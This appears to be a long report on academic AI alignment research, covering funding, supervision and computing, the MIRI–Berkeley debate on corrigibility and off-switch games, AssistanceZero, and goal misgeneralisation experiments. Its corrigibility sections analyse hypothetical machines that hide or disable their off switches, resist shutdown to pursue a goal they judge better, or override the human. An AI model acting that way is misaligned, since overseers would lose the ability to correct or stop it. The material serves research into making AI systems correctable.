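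Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has funded three of the professors. Hadfield-Menell won one of its early-career fellowships in 2022, in a category it calls "Alignment" (Schmidt Sciences, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*), and Steinhardt won one in 2023 (Schmidt Sciences, *Jacob Steinhardt*). Jin's support comes from a programme on the science of trustworthy AI, a phrase that can also cover fairness, privacy and ordinary reliability. Adding up such programmes without reading the individual proposals would overstate how much money goes to alignment.

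In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on "safe learning-enabled systems", partly funded by Open Philanthropy. It asked researchers to show with high confidence that a system containing learned parts would stay safe. That standard suits engineers. A proof about a drone could meet it more easily than a study of whether a chatbot has hidden goals, because an engineer can specify what counts as a crash. Public money on these terms probably helps a group like Fisac's more than one like Hadfield-Menell's.

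Some of the newer funding comes from the companies whose systems the groups study. OpenAI's alignment team is a partner in the Alignment Project, which funds Jin's lab. The promise FLI asks of its fellows covers jobs at such companies but not grants from them. An academic who relies on a company for part of her budget may be more cautious about criticising it, though Jin has ten funders and could manage without one of them.

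### Professors with other jobs

Four of the six professors whose groups appear above have gone on leave or taken on a substantial role outside their university, in addition to Dragan's move to Google DeepMind and Abbeel's to Amazon.

Steinhardt is chief executive of Transluce, which he co-founded to build tools for understanding and overseeing AI systems. SCAI's conference biography *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025) gives this as his main position and also lists his Berkeley professorship. The two jobs have related aims, and Transluce can employ engineers to build software that no doctoral student would have time to maintain. But running an organisation takes time that a professor could spend with students.

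Newcomers can also work with Steinhardt through MATS, a programme that pairs people entering alignment research with experienced mentors for a few months. MATS's *Transluce* promises more than two hours of individual meetings a week, which is more than many doctoral students get from their advisors. The programme is too short to replace a PhD, but it gives people who cannot get a place at Berkeley some of the supervision they wanted from one.

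Krueger has gone further. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He has taken leave from his faculty job for 2026 and is not accepting new students. Evitable argues that most current AI safety work is unlikely to be enough if alignment is hard, and that an indefinite pause is feasible if countries agree to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. If he is right, a year of campaigning may do more good than supervising another thesis. But only two years after he left Cambridge, applicants have lost an advisor who took extinction seriously as a research topic.

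Fisac co-founded a delivery-robot company, Vault Robotics, with a former student in 2023 and still runs his lab. Sadigh is on partial leave until May 2027, according to Stanford's page *Dorsa Sadigh*. Six of her 12 students have a second advisor, and for four of them it is Chelsea Finn, another Stanford roboticist. A second advisor protects a student whose main advisor becomes less available, and an applicant worried about losing an advisor could ask for one at the start.

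Universities tolerate outside work partly because they can't match what companies pay. A professor who consults or runs a start-up two days a week might resign if the university didn't allow it. Students are usually better off with a part-time advisor than with one who leaves, but a professor who can supervise six students well when working full time may manage only three or four when working part time.

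### More applicants than places

Dylan Hadfield-Menell asks prospective students on his homepage (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell*) to fill in a form instead of emailing him, because he gets too many inquiries to meet most of them before the university decides on admissions. This is fairer than replying to whoever writes the best email, but it means that most applicants have to choose a group without talking to the person who would supervise them for five years.

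Extra fellowships do little to relieve the shortage of advisors' time. They make a student cost the advisor less, but they don't give the advisor more hours. If a professor with six students takes on a seventh who has a fellowship, each student gets about 14% less of the professor's time. Funders who want more alignment researchers from universities therefore need more professors, or other people who can teach.

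Jin has chosen to run a very large group. Meeting each of her 50 members alone for half an hour a week would take her 25 hours, and she also gave 38 invited talks in 2025. Senior students and collaborators presumably handle much of the daily supervision, much as CHAI's doctoral students supervise its interns. The Jinesis AI Lab reports that its research assistants have gone on to PhD programmes at Toronto, Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge and elsewhere, so the group prepares people for other groups as well as training its own degree students.

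Short programmes also use doctoral students as teachers. Casper, Langosco and Usman Anwar, who each held at least one of the two fellowships, have mentored newcomers at ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. These programmes have become competitive. The Cooperative AI Foundation received more than 1,100 applications for 11 research fellowships, and three of the winners went to Jin's lab. Many of the other applicants were probably unsuitable, but a 1% acceptance rate suggests that there are fewer willing mentors than people who want to learn.

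### Computing power

A student can do a lot of alignment research with modest computing power, but it limits which experiments she can try. FLI gives each fellow $10,000 for research expenses, including travel and computing. A fellow who spent it all on renting high-end AI chips at $2.50 an hour would get 4,000 hours, enough to run eight chips for about three weeks. With that she could adapt a small language model to a new task dozens of times, or run a benchmark on several larger ones. She could not train a modern chatbot from scratch, which takes thousands of chips for months.

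The expense of training large models makes it difficult for university groups to study how a bad tendency develops during training. Suppose a student suspects that rewarding a model for solving programming problems teaches it to cheat. If she tests this on a small model and it doesn't cheat, it may not be capable enough to find a way, and she can't rule this out without repeating the experiment on a much larger model. A company already training a large model could check with far less extra expense.

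Several funders now pay for computing separately. In January 2024, the NSF began piloting a national AI research resource that gives American academics access to government and company computers. A large grant can also pay for a shared cluster, as long as the university has the space and staff to run it. These schemes help most with medium-sized experiments. They are not meant to let a doctoral student train a model that rivals a company's best, but few alignment projects need such a model.

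### Access to the models

Companies also keep the inner workings of their best models secret, a related problem that money cannot solve. Members of the public can send such a model a question and read the answer, which researchers call black-box access. White-box access would also let them see and change the numbers inside the network as it works. Casper, Ezell and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, Krueger and FLI's Max Tegmark, argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need more than black-box access.

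Much of the research described above depends on the kind of access a student has to a model. Jin's students can test whether a company's model will write propaganda by asking it to. Pan's method for questioning a model about its own internal activity needs white-box access. The study of safeguards that weaken during further training needs permission to train the model, which companies offer for some products, usually with restrictions. A student without white-box or training access has to use a model with published parameters, and then argue that the results carry over to models whose parameters are secret.

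This argument is reasonable for many questions, because the published models use similar designs and training methods. It is weakest for dangers that appear only in the most capable systems, which matter most for alignment. An academic may spend two years showing that a safeguard works on an older public model, then find that it fails on a company's new one.

Casper, Ezell and their colleagues discussed ways for auditors to examine secret models without stealing them, including technical controls and legal agreements. Such arrangements suit a professional auditor better than a doctoral student, who needs to try many ideas and publish the one that works. Open models give students that freedom, so academic groups have a professional interest in them, which is relevant when academics argue for them. Open models also let anyone remove the safeguards, and in 2025 Casper, Hadfield-Menell and others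 wrote about how to manage this risk.

### Public money since 2025

American professors have long paid for students with federal grants. Sadigh and Fisac each hold an NSF CAREER award, the foundation's main grant for new faculty, which is worth at least $400,000 over five years. If a student costs $90,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, $400,000 supports one student for a little over four years. A professor who wants a group of six needs several such grants at once.

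In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's annual budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut, but by then the foundation had cancelled more than a thousand existing grants, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation. Groups that study how AI could spread propaganda are more exposed to such cancellations than those that study robot safety. Uncertainty about funding can also reduce admissions even if the money eventually arrives, because a professor who admits a student in spring has to be fairly sure of paying her for five years.

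Private funders have filled part of the gap for alignment, but FLI has paused its fellowships and Open Philanthropy's have ended. Students therefore depend more on their advisors' grants than they did in 2022. Canada has used public money to attract researchers. CIFAR, a research organisation that runs much of the country's AI strategy, appointed Jin and Krueger to its AI chairs in 2025 (CIFAR, *Zhijing Jin*; *David Krueger*). A chair gives a professor money and time for research, but Krueger's leave began in 2026.

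## Did academic training change the questions alignment researchers ask?

Before Hadfield-Menell and Fisac had students of their own, MIRI's researchers asked alignment questions that few of those students would now choose for a thesis. They asked how an agent could trust a more capable successor, how it should decide when it has not had time to work out the relevant mathematics, and how its designers could make it accept correction. Russell's group at Berkeley took up only the question of correction. In the group's version, a machine accepts correction because it is trying to help a person whose goals it does not fully know. Researchers close to MIRI objected that this left out the case they feared most, a machine whose designers had made a mistake.

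### What MIRI was asking

Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a better machine to replace it. It can't foresee every decision its successor will make, so it has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both machines use the same rules of proof, the first must prove that whatever those rules prove is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, prevents this, because a consistent system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable here, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway.

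According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a machine that rewrites its own code has the same problem, because it cannot prove that even the reasoning it already uses is reliable. It could give its successor weaker rules and prove those reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses this difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, and cites a 2013 paper on it by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

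The question about mathematics concerns logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory handles ignorance about the world, such as how a coin will land, but it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. If someone offers a machine a bet that a certain digit of pi is 7, and nobody has computed that digit, the machine has enough information to work out the answer but may not have enough time. A sensible reasoner would put the chance at about one in ten, but the standard theory allows only zero or one.

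In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and three colleagues proposed logical induction as a solution to the problem of logical non-omniscience. It gives mathematical statements probabilities that improve with further computation. No trader with feasible computing power could make unlimited profits by betting against these probabilities while risking only a limited sum. FLI's 2015 grants, which went mostly to academics, also supported a 2017 paper on the same problem, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. At first, then, the new academic funding did not exclude MIRI's questions.

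Nate Soares and three co-authors set out the question about correction in 2015, calling a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats this definition, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their conditions. The system should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should neither prevent nor cause the button press, and should ensure that any new agents it creates are also corrigible. The rest of the time, it should pursue its ordinary goal.

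Meeting all of these conditions at once is hard. A machine with an expected reward of 100 points for running a factory and none for being off has an incentive to hide its shutdown button. If its designers offer it 200 points for shutting down, it has an incentive to press the button itself. If they offer exactly the reward it expects from carrying on, it has no incentive to hide or press the button, but it also has no incentive to protect it.

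### How Berkeley changed the question

The Berkeley researchers started from a different picture, in which the machine has no goal of its own to protect. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world;
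- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when they take those actions;
- $\Theta$, the possible values of a reward parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants and which only she observes;
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which is the same for both players;
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the probabilities of each starting state and parameter, which both players know;
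- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, the human and the robot see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Their shared objective is to maximise the expected total discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$. The robot doesn't know $\theta$, so it can do well only by learning what the human wants.

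Inverse reinforcement learning already let a machine infer goals from behaviour, but Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues saw two problems with using it alone. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to seek coffee for itself, when it should learn to make coffee for her. A reward shared by the robot and the person fixes this. Second, the usual methods assume the person acts as if nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach.

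In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 points to her and a staple 0.49. On her own she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was just making what she valued most, and had no prior knowledge of her tastes, would conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 points on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

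Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues also proved that one can find the best joint plan by solving a problem with a single decision-maker, who sees everything except $\theta$. The robot needs to track only the current state of the world and its beliefs about $\theta$. Such problems are hard, but AI researchers had studied them for decades and had programs for solving small ones.

### The off-switch game

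The same four researchers applied the idea to shutdown a few months later in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is.

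| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops only the bad actions. The robot would gain nothing by waiting if the switch turned it off at random. If lightning had a 40% chance of turning the robot off while it waited, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once. The Berkeley robot treats a press of the button as evidence about what the human wants. Soares and his co-authors had modelled it as an event in the world, which is why, in the Berkeley researchers' view, MIRI had only reached indifference.

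But if she errs with probability $e$ in either direction, waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$. When she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5. At $e = 0.4$ it is worth 2, the same as acting, so if she errs more often than that, the robot should ignore her.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait for the human only if she is wrong less often than its own best guess would be. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is more than a half, she must err less than $1-p$ of the time. A robot that is 60% sure will defer to someone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 95% sure will defer only if that person errs less than 5% of the time.

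Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}^H$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot knows little and she chooses well. The second is the expected loss from her interference if it had nothing to do with the action's value. The paper's extreme case is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Only the car knows what it should do, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

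Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. It would defer more often but be less useful, and the loss of usefulness would grow with the number of actions it could choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) tried several models of imperfect humans and again found, in all of them, that the robot would leave its switch alone only if it was uncertain.

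In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell stated as theorems that the robot has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off and that it is "provably beneficial". Both theorems depend on the assumptions of the game, and MIRI's side attacked those assumptions.

### A machine with a mistake in it

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when the designers get the reward function wrong. MIRI supported the work. The machine in the paper chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which.

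The machine has the right formula in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human advises. One time in twenty, the formula is wrong and $\theta$ is also 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45 to that average, so she would be better off without the machine.

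An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that continuing is better whatever $\theta$ is. If the programmers add a separate rule that forces the machine to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine does anything else. She gets 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the order, the faulty version will take it and the loss returns.

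Carey tried the obvious fixes. A large reward for shutting down makes even a machine that works correctly switch itself off, so it does nothing useful. Giving the machine exactly the reward it would have received had it kept running works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it, for example because the machine can reuse the button's parts.

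Overconfidence can cause a similar failure in the off-switch game, even without a sign error. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being good, but the designers have built the robot to believe the chance is 95%, and the human errs one time in ten. The robot calculates 9 points for acting and 8.5 for waiting, so it acts. At the true 60%, acting is worth 2 points and waiting 5. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct. Carey argued that designers most need an off switch when they have made an error of this kind and don't know it.

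Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong. He did not reject assistance games, and thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within them. But he disagreed with Berkeley about whether a researcher may assume, as the Berkeley theorem does, that the machine's initial beliefs are sound. He wanted a guarantee that would hold even if those beliefs were unsound.

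### Fully updated deference

A second objection applies even to a machine that starts out uncertain about its goal. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an unsigned article on Arbital, a website that published much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment, describes a machine that gives equal probability to three goals. It begins to pursue one of them, sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two. If a compromise between those two would score 50 out of 100, and the programmers, who know which is right, would score 70 after shutting the machine down, it should let them do so.

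But it can also avoid the switch, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal better than they could. If it expects to score 95 that way, it will resist shutdown. The Arbital article adds that a sufficiently intelligent machine will foresee this from the beginning, so it may not defer to people even while it is still uncertain about the goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges the same limitation. Its robot can learn about the human's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. The paper notes that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the numerical example, waiting for a person who errs one time in ten has an expected value of 5. The expected value would be 5.8 for a robot that could disable the switch without penalty and cut its own error rate to one in fifty.

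If the robot is right about those numbers, the human gains from its disobedience. She should worry only if it is confident and wrong. The Arbital article accepts this, and says designers could let a machine run without an off switch if they could write initial beliefs that would reliably lead it to people's true values. The article claims that by 2017 no formal proposal of that kind had survived criticism. A machine that learned all it could from bad initial beliefs would defend a bad goal as firmly as if its designers had programmed that goal directly.

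In an exchange published as *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten argued that developers didn't know how to make modern AI play assistance games at all. Russell replied in October 2022 that this was true only of systems that rely entirely on deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with methods people can program directly. He compared learning values to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, and argued that nobody would dismiss an algorithm for finding the root as merely moving the problem up a level.

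Russell also maintained that the machine would still allow shutdown, for the reasons in the original paper. He described a machine that starts with weak assumptions about what people want and gradually converges as it learns. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values would be much simpler than a list of all human values. But he thought if the rule led to the wrong values, the fact that the machine had learned them would not help anyone stop it.

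Russell's argument is stronger when the machine is still learning and its initial assumptions don't rule out the truth. Yudkowsky and Carey are right that the theorem gives no protection when those assumptions do rule it out, which is the situation MIRI had wanted a shutdown button for. The Berkeley researchers had answered the related question of when a well-designed machine should listen to people.

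Researchers are still working on both versions, sometimes together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, in which every act includes an instruction to shut down or not. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines how much a machine can learn by watching people who act as if they were alone. For example, a woman who wants tea has one best action, picking up the kettle, while a woman who would take any hot drink could equally well start the coffee machine. If a robot thinks the two equally likely and sees her pick up the kettle, it can be only two-thirds sure that she wants tea specifically, even if she never makes a mistake. The remedy is for both the person and the robot to reason about teaching and learning, an idea that Fisac, Gates and their colleagues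 had brought in from cognitive science.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds. At each step, the standard method had to consider every way of assigning one action to each goal the human might have. With ten actions and five possible goals, there are $10^5$, or 100,000, such combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) avoided this search by using the fact that the human knows her own goal, which made it possible to solve somewhat larger games. Its method also did not need to assume that she was perfectly rational.

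*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) was the next large step. The team, which included Russell and Dragan, built a game in which an assistant helps a human build a Minecraft-style house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The human can see a plan of the house, but the assistant can't. Correctly placing or breaking a block earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

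PPO, a popular learning algorithm, failed at this. It adjusts a network towards actions that led to more reward, but here much of the reward depended on the human, and an assistant that didn't know the plan usually placed blocks wrongly, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and his colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but noted that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. The best PPO version built 7% of the house.

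AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from choosing what to do. One neural network makes four predictions: which action looks best, how much reward will follow, which block belongs in each place, and what the human will do next. A search program uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before the assistant acts. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go in a similar way but was given the rules and the score. Training then teaches the network to match the search results and to predict the human's actual plan and moves. This assistant built 27% of the house, and simulated humans needed 158 actions instead of 200.

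How the human was simulated mattered as much as the algorithm. Models that assumed people choose nearly perfect actions finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Models that only imitated 18 recorded sessions were too slow, reaching 71% after twenty minutes, compared with 95% for real people. The best models combined imitation with planning. These results gave evidence for the Berkeley group's long-held argument that an assistant needs a realistic account of how people choose.

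Laidlaw and his colleagues used the better simulated human to compare their assistant with two others that used methods common in commercial AI. One predicted what the human would do next, as code-completion programs do. The other also learned to imitate an expert helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
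| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also preferred the assistant to the imitator, rating its helpfulness 3.1 on a scale of one to five, against 1.7 for the imitator. They rated an expert human helper 4.0. With the assistant, they finished the house in significantly fewer actions than they needed alone. When someone broke a misplaced block, the assistant often broke the neighbouring ones that were wrong for the same reason.

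This is good evidence that assistance games can train useful assistants, at least for building houses, but much weaker evidence about the dispute with MIRI. The game has no off switch, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's expectations about the goal were roughly right. The failure Carey described requires a machine whose expectations are badly wrong. Laidlaw and his colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply to this game.

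They suggested that developers could train chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model that knew the task would judge the result. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions, and less reason to mislead a user who can't check its work. The method would still depend on the simulated user and the judge being right, so a mistake by the designers could mislead the assistant here too.

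### Researchers before and during the PhD

Daniel Filan's interests changed more clearly than those of any other researcher in the group. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites his 2016 paper with Marcus Hutter and others for a third way to make agents accept changes, besides indifference and uncertainty. The agent acts as if nobody will ever alter its software, so it has no reason to prevent the alteration. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Filan asked whether the neurons of a trained network fall into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between them. Answering that question requires examining trained networks rather than reasoning about an idealised agent. In 2021 he, Stephen Casper, Critch, Russell and others reported that neurons often form such groups.

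Filan moved from one academic tradition, the mathematics of ideal agents, to another. Hutter was already a professor, so this was not a move from an amateur community to a university.

Rohin Shah had no earlier alignment questions to give up, because he came to alignment from program synthesis, when CHAI already offered a set of problems. In 2020, he and others showed that if the human's way of acting is fixed, finding the best assistant becomes a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. Laidlaw and his colleagues rely on this result. Shah's academic training came before his alignment work and shaped which alignment questions he could take up quickly.

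Caspar Oesterheld, one of FLI's fellows, is the best test case for whether a researcher can keep working on decision theory during a computer science PhD. He had written about decision theory and cooperation before his doctorate and continued to do so under his advisor, Vincent Conitzer. In a 2021 paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, they describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets a buyer buy at most one. The seller has put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

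A buyer who follows causal decision theory considers only what his choice can cause. The money is already in place, and at least one box must have a 50% chance or better of containing $3, so he values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it for $1. But whichever box he buys will contain money only 25% of the time, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents. The puzzle is close to those MIRI worked on, and it has an exact set-up that reviewers can check. In 2023 Oesterheld and Conitzer also published a theory of rational choice under limited computing power with Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher. Conitzer works on game theory and had his own reasons to be interested in these questions. A student whose advisor trained neural networks would have had a harder time pursuing them.

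Carey also kept working on his original question. He later took a doctorate in statistics at Oxford, and in 2023 he and Tom Everitt proposed further conditions for human control. *Corrigibility Transformation* lists them: the system should shut down on request, keep people informed enough to know when to request it, and cause no harm by shutting down.

Critch had a mathematics PhD before he helped invent logical induction, so doctoral training in itself does not push people away from MIRI's questions. An advisor's field seems to matter more. But these are a few well-known people who chose their own programmes, and machine learning changed greatly in the same years. Their careers are evidence of what was possible for a student, but not of how often training changed someone's mind.

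### Thought experiments and present systems

Jacob Steinhardt, who took the academic route himself, thought machine learning had gone too far towards what he called the Engineering approach to its risks. His 2022 essay *More Is Different for AI* contrasts this with a Philosophy approach. Engineers start from problems they can see in present systems and ask which will get worse. Philosophers start from a very advanced system and reason about what it would do, often using thought experiments only loosely connected to present technology. In law, for example, an engineer might ask how to regulate driverless cars, while a philosopher might ask whether AI in the courts could undermine democracy.

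MIRI's successor problem clearly fits the Philosophy approach, and AssistanceZero fits the Engineering one. The off-switch game is harder to classify. It is a thought experiment about a machine nobody had built, but Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues wrote it as a small game with numbers and theorems.

Steinhardt argued that larger systems often acquire abilities that nobody designed, so researchers who study only present systems will miss some dangers. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he proposed thought experiments as another basis for forecasting what future systems will do. A reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another essay in the series, objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from engineering, and asked for a case in which philosophers had predicted better. Someone, apparently Steinhardt, replied that machine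 learning usually mixes 95% empiricism with 5% philosophy, and recommended something closer to half and half.

The reader had a fair point. Even if present systems are a poor guide, thought experiments may not be a better one. Still, few people are better placed than Steinhardt to notice what academic training leaves out. He helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave many students a reason to work on measurable faults, and six years later he wanted the field to spend more time on dangers that nobody could yet measure.

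### What was left behind

The definition of the assistance game explains why two of MIRI's questions disappeared from the Berkeley programme. It places the robot outside the world it acts on, so the robot's own program is not part of the state, and the robot cannot rewrite it and has no successor to reason about. The definition also sets no limit on how much the robot can calculate, so it never has to guess whether a theorem is true before it has time to prove it. Both omissions are reasonable in a study of how people and machines cooperate, but even a perfect solution to assistance games would not answer either question.

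MIRI continued to treat these questions as central. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and so must reason about their own limits and successors. It cites the assistance-game paper alongside MIRI's own work, so at least some MIRI researchers were following Berkeley's work.

Researchers in logic and philosophy have continued to work on some of the questions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way, and proposes two that avoid the problem. In philosophy, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions one of MIRI's old conditions for accepting correction, that a machine must not cause its own shutdown. A machine that foresees a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to turn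 it off.

The complaints from MIRI's side are mostly about whether designers' mistakes can be corrected. Carey and Yudkowsky both argued that a safe design must allow for such mistakes, and assistance games do this only when the mistakes are small enough for the machine to overcome by learning. Steinhardt had the broader concern that researchers were neglecting to reason about systems that do not exist yet, but he did not ask machine-learning students to return to work on Löb's theorem.

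As early as 2014, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gave a reason not to miss the older work. It argued that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a machine that acted only on proofs would be too inefficient to be intelligent. Its proofs would also rest on assumptions about the world that it could not prove. This is a strong argument against building such machines, and it makes the Löbian obstacle less urgent for systems that learn from data. The question behind the obstacle remains, because such a system could also help build its successor, and people would still need some reason to trust the result.

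## Which research methods came with academic training?

Most of the doctoral students who took up alignment studied trained systems rather than idealised agents, using methods that machine-learning departments already taught. They turned arguments into small experiments, trained attackers to find where a good system fails, and wrote standard tests for comparing systems. These methods gave alignment researchers evidence they had lacked, but also made some questions much easier to publish on than others.

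### Turning an argument into an experiment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem of learned optimisation, in which a trained system itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. MIRI supported the work, which was an argument without experiments. Programmers pick an objective and adjust a system until it scores well on it. In the paper's terms, outer alignment means making that objective match what the programmers want. Inner alignment means making the system pursue that objective, rather than some other goal that happened to produce good scores in training. The paper's main analogy is with people. Evolution selected them for spreading their genes, but many choose to have no children.

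A simpler example is a maze in which every door is red. A program that gets a point for reaching a door could equally well learn to reach red things, and nobody could tell the difference during training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate skilfully to the red objects.

Two years later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented the first experiments to show this happening. Their best-known test went as follows:

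1. They took CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else.
2. They trained a neural network on 100,000 levels with the PPO algorithm. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.
3. They tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place that the player could reach.
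4. They counted two kinds of failure separately. A player that died or got stuck lacked ability. A player that missed the coin but reached the end had the ability and was pursuing something else.
5. They estimated how often a player that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident.

The trained player generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. But it picked up the coin more often than a player that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some effect. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the player became much better at going for it. A training run took about 30 hours on one graphics chip, which most departments could afford.

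The goals "go right" and "go to the end wall" would produce the same behavior in this test, so Langosco and his co-authors made the end wall passable. The player reached it 114 times and went through to the right every time. But PPO also trains a second part of the network, the critic, to predict future reward, and its prediction was highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, which the red-door argument gave no reason to expect.

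Two of the other tests came from posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. Matthew Barnett had suggested a game that rewards a player for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained a player on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It took detours to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

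People on the forum could therefore already think of good experiments. The paper added repeated runs, comparisons and a definition that reviewers could check. The definition compares two explanations of a recorded sequence of moves, $\tau$. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some goal, and the other as a device following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns a low reward in the test and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, so the agent explanation makes the moves more likely. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a player heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for one that had only memorised a route. Langosco and his co-authors acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

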